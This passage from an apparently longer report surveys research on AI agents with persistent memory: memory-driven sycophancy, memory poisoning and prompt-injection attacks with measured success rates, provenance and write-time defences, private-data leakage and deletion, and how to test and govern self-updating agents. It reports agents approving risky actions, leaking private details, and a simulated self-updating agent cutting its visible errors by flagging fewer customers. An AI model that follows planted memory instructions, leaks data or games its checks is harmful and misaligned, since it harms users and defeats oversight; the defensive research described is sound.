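On the tool tasks, the agents could rewrite memory entries but not search the web, and the improvement was smaller. Across the nine models, unsafe behaviour in the third round fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Memory was also not the main problem on these tasks, because the models forwarded private details and approved risky actions regardless of what they remembered. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour was 89.2% with and without memory, and Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly worse without it.

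### Agreeing with what a user once believed

A memory can also bias an agent's answers towards a user's opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. It usually occurs when the user states an opinion in the current message. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the opinion comes from an earlier conversation. For example, a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks a neutral question about this, the agent treats the earlier remark as evidence.

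In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked models factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. The memory lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of its answers that matched that wrong answer from 24.3% to 52.3%. Some answers matched even without the memory because a model can make the same mistake on its own.

Keeping the complete history instead of a summary doesn't solve the problem. On the benchmark's factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 49.1% with no memory and 30.6% with the entire earlier dialogue in its prompt. The model still gave the user's old remarks too much weight.

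An agent that ignored its memories would avoid this error but fail other parts of the benchmark. In two of the five types of task, such as making a recommendation, the agent has to use a preference. In the other three, a memory is related to the question but should not determine the answer. For example, the expense agent should book an aisle seat for an employee who prefers one, but it should follow company policy on minibar charges even if the employee once said they count as meals. *Know It, Act on It* found the opposite error, in which agents recalled a user's preference but failed to act on it. Giving memories more or less weight will therefore fix one error but worsen the other.

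Ordinary memory tests seldom expose this kind of sycophancy. Xiang and colleagues checked four of them and found that the system failed to retrieve the evidence and answered wrongly in 47% to 66% of all cases. It retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14%. Better retrieval would raise scores on those tests, but it could also put more of a user's mistaken beliefs into the prompt.

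### Newer models and longer use

Most of the models in these safety experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising when a precedent doesn't apply. GPT-5 resisted the biased ratings better than the older GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so general ability alone does not ensure resistance. Resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the fewest harmful requests on BrowserART, both before and after it gained experience, but the most in the household tests.

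The experiments were also short compared with months of daily work, lasting from three rounds to about 800 tasks, and the longest used a single model. A small increase after 800 tasks can't show what happens after 50,000, especially if one misleading success can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

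There is even less evidence on whether repairs last. Chen and colleagues found that researchers often test whether a defence blocks a harmful action, but rarely whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. After a developer deletes the expense agent's note allowing claims without receipts, the agent may write it again if it still has the record of the manager's exception and still saves whatever worked.

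## Planted memories and leaked personal data

An outsider can also deliberately change how an agent behaves in later sessions by planting false or harmful content in its memory. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

### Why a stored attack outlasts its source

Agents that read email and web pages are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a user preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

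Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that starting a new session stops the first attack but not the second. The attacker needs no further access, and the session in which the harm occurs may contain nothing suspicious except the agent's own note. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for self-modifying agents, and report that all 40 persisted and that the framework's security scanner blocked one. Both figures can be right only if the blocked attack also got in by another route.

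### Routes into the store

Web pages and documents are the easiest way to plant a memory, because the attacker needs no account. The agent reads a page during an ordinary task and saves some of its content to memory. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that false content changed behaviour more often when it arrived through tools or other agents than when a user typed it.

Users can also plant false memories through ordinary conversation. A user who lies to a private assistant mostly harms themselves, but if several people share an agent's memory, one person's lie can affect the others. Agents that share a memory store face the same risk, since one compromised agent can write a note that all the others read.

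An attacker can also corrupt the agent's records of its own work, for example by getting it to store a bad procedure as a successful one. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to copy the most similar past run, and this attack exploits that tendency.

### Early attacks and the ChatGPT demonstration

AgentPoison (2024) planted examples in an agent's memory, where they stayed unused until a request contained a chosen trigger. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports that it had a high success rate with very few planted records. MINJA (2025) needed no direct access to the memory store. The attacker only sent requests that led the agent to write the malicious records itself. Chu gives its injection success rate as 98.2%, which measures how often the content got into memory, not how often it caused harm.

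*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that these attacks rest on impractical assumptions, because an attacker would need the user's credentials to reach either the memory store or the agent. This objection is fair for a private assistant but weaker for an agent that many customers use, since the attacker can be one of those customers.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save a false memory about the user, without the attacker needing such access. OpenAI at first closed his report as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He then planted an instruction that made the Mac version of ChatGPT send the user's conversations to his server, including those in later sessions. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the channel he had used to extract the data, but untrusted content could still write memories.

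*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that text in outside content could still make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about users. These facts later affected the assistants' behaviour when relevant. Adding warnings to the prompt did not consistently help.

### Measurements on five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* tracks one piece of planted text while an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna handles ordinary office work, travel, banking or team messages for 3 to 35 sessions. The researchers append the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and do not intervene again. They then repeat the test with text that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has refined for each memory system.

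The table shows how often the text entered memory, in how many runs the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session, and what share of all later tasks this affected. Graphiti is the graph software behind Zep.

| | Stored, plain text (%) | Runs affected, plain (%) | Later tasks affected, plain (%) | Runs affected, refined (%) | Later tasks affected, refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
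| A-MEM | 98.9 | 45.7 | 21.0 | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.8 | 38.7 | 20.4 | 66.7 | 29.8 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 24.7 | 7.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 39.8 | 21.0 |

Four of the systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, so they differed mostly at retrieval. Graphiti kept the whole session but returned only short facts about relationships, which often left the attacker's text out. Mem0 stored the text less often, so the loss of detail that hurt it in recall tests probably gave it some protection here.

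The refined text often had less immediate effect. With A-MEM, the share of runs in which the agent obeyed immediately fell from 25.3% to 19.4%, but the share of later tasks affected doubled. With Mem0, the share of runs with immediate obedience fell from 21.0% to 9.7%. A company that checked only the session in which the text arrived would have underestimated the attack.

The planted text also spread. An agent that follows a false instruction may record what it did, creating a second memory that supports the first. With the refined text in A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained planted content included such copies.

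A store full of harmless memories weakened the attack. In longer runs that covered all four kinds of work and began with about 48 earlier conversations, the share of later tasks affected ranged from zero for Letta to 5.3% for Memora. But the runs averaged about 22 task sessions, so the small risk per task added up, and with Memora the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.2% of runs.

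Yang and colleagues found the same broad pattern in three other models. A-MEM and Memora were among the more vulnerable systems, and Graphiti was the least vulnerable. None of the four models was its developer's most capable, so the rates may differ for the strongest agents. The attacks also happen outside laboratories, and the paper cites a February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of assistants' memories for profit.

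### False statements that contain no instruction

Many defences look for instructions to the agent. Karunanidhi tested an attack that contained none. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

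The store was part of Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. Its screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. A text filter cannot detect a wrong playlist count without the correct count to compare it with. For an expense agent, a dangerous equivalent would be a harmless-looking note that gives the wrong bank account for a supplier.

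The attack was more targeted than the 1.2% figure suggests, because every question had three false statements written specifically for it. For each of the 120 questions, the top search result was a false statement. An attacker who did not know what users would ask would do less damage.

### Ranking memories by source

If a filter can't judge whether a statement is true, the system can at least record where it came from. This record is called provenance. Aegis labels every memory by the channel it arrived through, and a program may not claim a higher trust level than its own. When the agent searches, Aegis adds a bonus for trusted sources. Leaving out minor terms, the score is

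$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust}$$

Trust is 0 for web pages and tool results and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A planted memory therefore outranks a genuine one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the product's default weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin is 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the margin, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then set $w_t$ to 0.35 and $w_s$ to 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 30.0% to 47.5%.

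The stronger setting also blocked genuine evidence from untrusted sources. In another test, with no attack, all the genuine evidence came from such sources, and accuracy fell from 85.8% without the source bonus to 4.2% with it because none of the evidence reached the model. If a supplier's email correctly announced that its form now takes euros, an expense agent with this setting might never see the announcement again. The failure would at least be visible, since in 96% of the answers in this test the agent admitted that it didn't know.

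Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, but he tested only two settings. Weights of 0.25 and 0.50 would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to stop an average attack of this kind, although a more determined attacker could probably exceed it. Instead of lowering the score of untrusted text, he suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but he has not built this.

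A source label also has to stay with information when an agent rewrites it. Suppose an expense agent reads a web page and later summarises it in its notes. Because the agent wrote the summary, a careless system will label it as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and argues that the system should bind a memory's authority to its original source when writing it. The summary would then keep the web page's low trust level however many times the agent rewrote it. According to Karunanidhi, an attacker can also launder content by having a trusted tool repeat it or by fabricating other sources that agree with it.

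### Separating data from instructions

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from authority to influence an action. An agent may need to keep a supplier's email, but the email should not be able to authorise a payment. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a check just before the agent acts. The check looks up the memory's source in the platform's own records, which the agent's summaries cannot change, and decides whether a memory from that source has enough authority for an action that risky. A web page could then help an expense agent choose a hotel but not change where the company sends money.

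Other systems prevent untrusted text from changing which steps a program takes. This addresses hidden instructions, but Karunanidhi notes that it does not stop an agent from accepting false information. If an agent follows the correct payment procedure with a false account number, the money still goes to the wrong account.

The simplest restriction is on who can write to memory. A company can make a store of shared rules read-only, as Anthropic's hosted service allows, and require a person to approve changes. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that the permissive writing and retrieval policies that help agents with long tasks also give attackers more opportunities. For example, an agent that couldn't save anything from error messages would be hard to poison, but it would also never learn from them that a form expects amounts in cents.

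### Why a check at writing can miss later harm

Gao and colleagues tested defences with 1,227 attacks of three kinds. In a direct attack, a single record states something false outright, such as a new address for a company's software service. In a split attack, several records look harmless individually but cause harm when the agent reads them together. For example, one note might say a supplier has two accounts, another might say the second account processes payments faster, and a third might give that account's number. A dormant attack has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the end-of-month report.

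The table gives the average share of attacks that changed the agent's answer, across ten models, and its accuracy when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct (%) | Split (%) | Dormant (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Lower rank for unreliable sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
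| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

A check made when a record is written happens before anyone knows which other records the agent will read with it, or for which task. Blocking everything that might become harmful would also block useful records, such as a correct note that a supplier has a second account. Source ranking worked well against split attacks because they need several planted records to appear in the same search and can fail if one is missing.

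Gao and colleagues describe this as a structural blind spot, but the consistency check prevented almost two thirds of the dormant attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the judge prevented three quarters. Some dormant records look suspicious as soon as the agent writes them. One example in the paper is an instruction to send a hidden copy of every monthly financial report to an outside address. The attacks were a fixed set, though, and an attacker who knew about a check could write text to get around it.

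*Hidden in Memory* examined another possible signal, the model's internal activity while it reads. A simple classifier using this activity scored the poisoned example higher in 93% to 99% of random pairs of one poisoned and one clean example. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even rare false alarms matter. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on five ordinary LoCoMo conversations, using Mem0 and a small Gemini model.

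| Defence | Extra tokens (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases at writing | 0 | None |
| Block on text that did not come from the user | 0 | None |
| Language model that checks each message at writing | 1.5 | 0.4% of messages |
| Language model that checks each memory at reading | 3.0 | 2.2% of memories checked |

None of the defences measurably lowered accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The second row doesn't show how source checks would perform in practice, because these conversations have no outside sources, so the defence had nothing to block.

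The check at reading rejected 2.2% of retrieved memories, but each question retrieves ten, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An independent reviewer examined 50 of the rejected memories and found nothing in 48 of them that justified rejection. The model could reject the same memory again whenever a search returned it. It judged each short memory without seeing the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests showing it both, which would use more tokens.

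Other defences can reduce normal performance much more. Bhowmik cites an earlier test of prompt-injection detection in which false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a standard filter for unusual-looking text barely reduced the attacks and lowered accuracy to 61.3% when there was no attack.

### Private information in the wrong place

An attacker can also extract information from an agent's memory. If an expense agent keeps all employees' claims in one store, a search for similar hotel bills may put a colleague's bill into the context window. The person asking can then try to get the agent to repeat it. An instruction not to reveal other people's data is weak protection, because the data is already in the model's context. A safer design uses ordinary code to restrict the search to records that the person is allowed to see, or gives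 each person a separate store.

An agent can carry information between settings even when it keeps separate stores. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "scope" to mean which users, tasks and tools may use a stored item, and warns that private memories can leak across users or sessions when scope isn't enforced. Suppose an employee, Marta, tells the expense agent that her March claims are late because she is having chemotherapy. The accounts department may need an explanation, but her manager may have no right to know. If the manager asks why the team's spending fell in March, a search by meaning could easily return Marta's message, even though nobody has attacked the system and both people are authorised to use it.

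Recording the source would not be enough here, because the message is true and came from a trusted employee. The system also has to record why Marta shared it, and every summary must keep that restriction. Otherwise, the agent can end up treating private information as free to share, just as it can end up treating false information as reliable.

### Following one deleted fact

In June, Marta asks the company to delete what she said about her treatment. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that current language models fail to delete information on request, even when they respond that they have forgotten it. The software that holds the records therefore has to delete them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deletion from forgetting, which only makes a memory less likely to be retrieved and leaves some form of it in the store.

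| Place | What may remain after the company deletes Marta's message | What complete deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Her words in later messages that quoted them, in backups and in old versions of the file | Erasing every copy |
| Summary | "Marta's March claims were late for medical reasons" | Finding each summary that used the message and rewriting it |
| Derived lesson | "Accept late claims from staff who are having treatment" | Tracing the lesson to its sources and checking what it reveals |
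| Weights | A tendency to connect Marta with illness | Removing the training that included the message, or retraining without it |

Ohrimenko shows that deleting only the messages that match a search is not enough, because messages in a conversation depend on one another. A search of the raw log for "chemotherapy" would find the original message but not a later reply that said "I hope the treatment goes well". Her system, DellM, records these dependencies in a graph and uses it to decide what else to remove. She reports a high deletion rate with little loss of usefulness.

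*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from. When the company destroys the key to Marta's message, every summary and lesson derived from it becomes unreadable too, including the copies in backups.

In the paper's test on 128 conversation sessions with 35 secrets to forget, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered all 35 secrets after ordinary deletion. The attacker recovered 22 when each memory had an independent key and none when the keys were linked.

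Linked keys also destroy a lot of harmless material. If a summary draws on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the summary survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When 1% of messages are deleted, a summary of five messages has a 95% chance of surviving, but one that draws on 137 has only a 25% chance. Typical summaries in the paper drew on more than a hundred messages, partly because they built on earlier summaries, and deleting 1% of messages erased 74.8% of all derived memories. The company could rewrite them from the remaining records, but that would take many model calls. Basing each summary on fewer messages would reduce the loss.

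Finding a lesson derived from Marta's case takes a search, and deciding whether it could identify her takes judgement. "Ask for a reason before rejecting a late claim" reveals nothing about her, even if her case was the only source. "Accept late claims from staff who are having treatment" could identify her in a small office. A search for her name would miss both lessons, and deleting every lesson whose key links it to her records would erase both.

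Data is hardest to delete from the weights. If the company trained a separate LoRA module on the March sessions, it can remove the module, but the agent then loses everything else it learned from them. The company can train a new module without Marta's message if it still has the other records. If her message went into a model that the provider updates every few hours, all later versions build on weights the message influenced, so exact removal would require repeating every update since March.

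Machine unlearning is cheaper than retraining a model from scratch. Developers train the existing model further so that it stops producing the unwanted information. The result is hard to check because a model that no longer answers "Why were Marta's claims late?" might still reveal the reason in reply to a different question. A company can avoid the problem by removing personal details before training and keeping them only in a store where it can trace and erase them.

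## Can an agent that keeps changing be tested and governed?

A safety test result may no longer apply if the agent later writes notes that change what it does. This is the main reason for letting deployed agents change only through tested releases, and the evidence on drift and poisoning supports it. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused 99.4% of malware requests without memory and 54.4% with memory, although its weights were the same.

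### How many runs a guarantee takes

Suppose a developer gives the expense agent 300 fraudulent claims in independent runs, and the agent refuses every one. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the failure rate were above about 1%, 300 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to ten failures in every 1,000 fraudulent claims. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

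If the developer deploys 5,000 identical copies that cannot change, the same 300 runs cover all of them. If each copy keeps its own notes, the developer soon has 5,000 different agents. Giving each one the same guarantee takes

$$5{,}000 \times 300 = 1.5 \text{ million runs}$$

and repeating the test every month takes 18 million runs a year.

Testing a sample is cheaper. One run on each of 300 randomly chosen copies limits the average failure rate of all 5,000 to about 1%, but it can miss a few very bad copies. If ten copies have learned to approve every fraudulent claim, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

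$$\left(1 - \frac{300}{5{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 54\%$$

The average failure rate could be as low as 0.2% while ten companies use an agent that approves everything.

The figure of 1.5 million assumes that testing one copy reveals nothing about the others. The copies share weights and instructions, so the true number is probably lower. How much lower depends on how strongly their notes affect them. The calculation also assumes that the test claims resemble real ones, which is a problem for frozen agents too.

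With fixed versions, investigators can also rerun the same version after an accident, and they know who approved it. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points out that banks' rules for managing models presuppose a version with an owner, a test result and an approval, but an agent that rewrites itself continuously has none of these.

### What it costs to keep an agent fixed

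An agent that doesn't learn after deployment repeats its mistakes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the usual cycle, in which staff patch a prompt and close the ticket, but the same kind of mistake eventually returns. After 500 days, the system may be no better than when it was deployed.

It also goes out of date. Akhtyamov simulated an agent that screens alerts about a lender's customers and flags or clears each one. Partway through the simulation, the regulator reinterpreted the rule, and the agent started flagging customers it should have cleared. The table shows how many more errors it made during the adjustment period than an agent that received the correct update immediately.

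| | Ownership threshold rises | Some alerts no longer count | Ownership calculated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 498 | 780 | 498 |
| A person updates it after 2,000 cases | 295 | 455 | 293 |
| It updates itself without a proper test | 139 | 940 | 1,126 |
| It updates itself through a test | 82 | 236 | 228 |

Without an update, the share of customers wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to between 27% and 37%. But in two of the three cases, updating without a proper test was worse than not updating. Analysts in the simulation review every flagged customer and only 5% of cleared ones, so an agent can reduce its visible errors by flagging fewer people. When some alerts stopped counting, the agent updated without a proper test ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged.

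The experiment used simple programs, with no language model, for both the agent and the system that proposed changes, and it assumed the 2,000-case delay. Its results therefore don't predict how often real agents would go wrong, but they show that both freezing an agent and letting it change freely can do harm.

### Matching the control to the risk

A middle position is to let an agent make some changes freely and restrict others, depending on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. For the expense agent, the rules might look like this:

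| Change | If it is wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| A note on one form's date format | The form rejects the entry | The agent writes it, and the system keeps the old version |
| A rule that all copies read | Every copy repeats the error | Tests and a person's approval |
| A supplier's bank account | Money goes to the wrong place | Only the accounts department can change it |
| An update to the weights | Any task could suffer | A full release test |

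*ETA* (2026) applies this approach to agents that control physical actions. The agent may propose updates to its written skills, but it cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules, and the software tests each update before use. Some updates also have a narrow scope, such as one kind of playbook that the agent loads only when the environment and the exact task match those it came from.

An agent or developer has to judge the risk of a change before seeing its effects. A note saying "Claims without receipts can go through" looks like a minor point of procedure, but it could lead to hundreds of improper payments. The note is easy to delete, but by then the company may not be able to recover the money. Zhou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for coding agents, where a permissive system accumulates outdated memories and conflicting skills, while a strict one throws away useful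 lessons.

### Keeping versions and going back to them

Versioned memory keeps a record of every change. In Anthropic's hosted stores, each edit creates a version that no one can alter, and each edit by an agent is linked to the session in which the agent made it. A company that finds a bad note can look up when it was added and what the agent was doing at the time.

Anthropic keeps the most recent versions of a file indefinitely but may delete others after 30 days. If a company tests its agents once a month, it could discover a fault after the last good version of a frequently edited file has been deleted. Exporting the history regularly avoids this. The service also has no restore command, so a program has to fetch the old text of each file and write it back.

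*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's whole memory after every write and can restore any of them. This matters when one bad note has influenced others, because restoring a single file would leave the rest in place. But restoring a snapshot also erases every good lesson the agent has learned since it was taken.

Su and colleagues compared restoring a snapshot with telling the model to ignore later information. On questions about long conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.3% with the instruction alone, 19.3% with the instruction and the full history, and 36.1% with a restored snapshot. Larger models might follow the instruction better, but restoring a snapshot doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

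Users can also ask ChronoMem in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version, for example the one from before a certain trip. It chose the correct version for only 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. A wrong choice can delete versions the user wanted to keep, because ChronoMem discards all versions later than the one it restores. Administrators would do better to make a backup and then select a version by its identifier.

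Restoring an agent's notes from Monday also doesn't reverse a payment it made on Tuesday. Even restoring notes is uncommon. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed.

### Read-only stores and human approval

When a developer makes a shared store read-only, Anthropic's service enforces this in the file system, so the restriction holds even if a malicious web page causes the model to try to write to the store. Stores are writable by default, so developers have to set this restriction themselves.

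Read-only stores also make testing easier. If all 5,000 expense agents read the same approved notes and keep no private ones, they are identical again, so 300 runs cover them all. Each agent could still write proposed lessons to a separate store that no agent reads until a person has approved them.

Reviewing every lesson that agents propose takes a lot of work. If each of 5,000 agents proposes two lessons a week and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 500 hours a week, or more than 12 full-time jobs. Merging duplicates first would reduce the work. Reviewers can also miss problems, since sensible-looking advice has sometimes made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests.

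People may therefore contribute more by deciding what counts as a correct result. When Akhtyamov tested changes against past cases marked under the old rule, the system rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right, because correct updates looked like mistakes under that rule. To fix this, a person wrote the new rule as a short program, which corrected the answers for all the old cases. A reviewer has to check only that program, but the agent will learn any error in it.

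### Transactions for memory writes

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Suppose the travel form switches from cents to euros. The agent has to correct a note, replace a script that multiplies by a hundred, and mark its old examples as outdated. If it stops after the first step, the note will be correct but the script will still enter cents. A transaction would keep the old, consistent versions in use until all three changes were ready. ChronoMem uses a transaction to save the new event, the snapshot and the pointer to the current version together.

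A database transaction can't undo a payment or an email, because the database doesn't control them. Software that spans several systems can instead use a saga, which pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. For a mistaken payment, this might be a refund request. The request may fail and leaves its own record, so a saga may repair the damage but doesn't return the systems to their earlier state.

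Transactions also don't show whether new information is true. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by sorting claims into accepted facts, pending claims, and a history of rejected or replaced ones. If an email says the travel form will soon take euros, the agent can store the claim as pending and keep entering cents until it has confirmation.

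MemTact trains a model by trying five possible actions on the same memory and comparing each result with the correct one. It produced exactly the right memory in 66.4% of test cases, but 25.3% of the records it wrote as accepted facts should not have been accepted. For an adapted version of Mem0, that error rate was 34.3%. All the methods ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better, but an error rate of one in four is too high for unsupervised changes to payment details.

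### Testing a change before it takes effect

A regression test checks whether a change breaks something that used to work. In Akhtyamov's simulation, each proposed change had to pass two checks on past cases. It had to reduce the type of error it was meant to fix by a statistically significant amount, and make no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong.

One proposed change would have stopped the agent from treating an official designation as a reason to flag a customer. It removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong (12.9%), so the system rejected it. Over 90 runs, 144 of 7,449 proposals passed the test, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of past cases. When the agent checked only that visible errors fell, it accepted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful.

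Akhtyamov acknowledges that the clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the separate cases came from the same source as the test cases. The test also blocked the correct change in half of the runs in the hardest setting, because random errors pushed the number of spoiled answers over the limit. Raising the limit to 1% fixed this without letting in any harmful changes.

Small losses can also add up. If 20 successive changes each spoil 0.5% of the remaining correct answers, the agent loses almost 10% of its original correct answers, even though every change passed testing. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) therefore reruns every test case with all the current changes active. The check fails if any earlier case gets worse by more than a set amount, even if others improve. It can detect only the problems that its cases and measurements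 cover. Because it measures task performance, an agent could pass while becoming more willing to help with fraud.

Repeated testing also makes it likely that some worthless changes will be accepted by chance. If each worthless change has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement, an agent that proposes 200 of them will get about five accepted. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent a fixed error budget for all its changes and issues a certificate for each one it accepts. The base model stays frozen, and only a small adapter and the harness can change. This makes the agent easier to audit but limits what it can learn, because the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. On 52 programming tasks, the system's mechanisms raised the number solved by four with one strong model and by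 five with another.

Testing an agent that keeps changing also requires new comparison data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for one such test but requires fresh reference data after each accepted change. A company with few tasks could take longer to collect that data than to write the updates.

### Retesting agents in use

Even a good test before each change will miss some problems, so developers also need to retest deployed agents. Chen and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of test requests with and without a proposed change, then repeating them after later updates. Developers compare the results with the original baseline and roll back if they confirm drift.

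A retest of the expense agent should use a copy of its current memory, because a test with empty memory would show only how the agent behaved on its first day. The copy should be separate from the live system, or the agent might store the fraudulent test claims as real experience. Some requests should be new each time, in case the agent's notes contain answers to the old ones.

The timing of tests determines how long a fault can last. If faults appear at random and tests take place every 30 days, a detectable fault will last 15 days on average before the next test. Testing after a set number of memory changes may be better than testing by date, since a busy agent can change more in a day than an idle one does in a month. A company could also retest immediately after unusual events, such as the first refund or the first claim approved without a receipt.

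### Controls for text and for weights

Most of these controls work better for text, but weights have one advantage.

| Control | Notes and other text | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | A person can read what changed | Developers can save each version but can't read the difference |
| Rollback | Can restore everything or remove one note | Can restore a saved version or remove an added module, but not one lesson |
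| Read-only access | The file system blocks changes | The provider stops training |
| Human approval | Reviewers read the lesson | Reviewers see the training data and test results |
| Transactions | Related edits take effect together | The server switches to a complete new version |
| Regression tests | Feasible for each change | Feasible for each version |
| Retesting | Needed for every private store | One test can cover all users of a shared model |

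If a developer has saved a model's earlier weights, loading them restores the old model exactly, though without anything it learned later. In that case, Lin and colleagues go too far in describing weight changes as irreversible on the grounds that developers can't roll them back precisely.

The advantage of storing what an agent learns in its weights is that many users can share one version. Cursor updates its model every few hours and can test each version once for everyone. If five thousand agents each keep private notes, the notes are much easier to read than weights, but the agents are harder to test because they don't share one version.

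Akhtyamov notes that a complete record of changes to an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee the same behaviour later, because the provider may update the model or a tool may return different data. A company that wants to reproduce an old decision has to record the model version, its settings and the tool results as well as the agent's notes.

### What a system card can cover

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before release. A card can include tests with memory, but it can't cover the notes that a particular customer's agent will write six months later. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose refusal rate dropped with memory. A card that listed only the rate without memory would have been accurate but would not have shown the drop.

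To show how memory affects safety, a card would need to report results from the same tests run twice, once with an empty memory store and once after a stated amount of work, and describe what the store contained. A score for how well the model uses a memory tool doesn't show this, because an agent can accurately recall a bad precedent. If a card lacks this comparison, buyers should treat its safety results as applying to the model without accumulated memory.

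### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but only if it classifies them as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness or sifts job applications is high-risk, while one that fills in expense forms probably isn't, though it could become high-risk if the company used the agent's records to evaluate employees' conduct.

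These obligations do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the law treats the system as new and requires another assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

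Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining for which the provider has defined the limits and the expected effects on performance. Akhtyamov argues that an agent could qualify if the documentation listed every kind of edit the agent can make and the test that each edit must pass. No regulator has reviewed this proposal.

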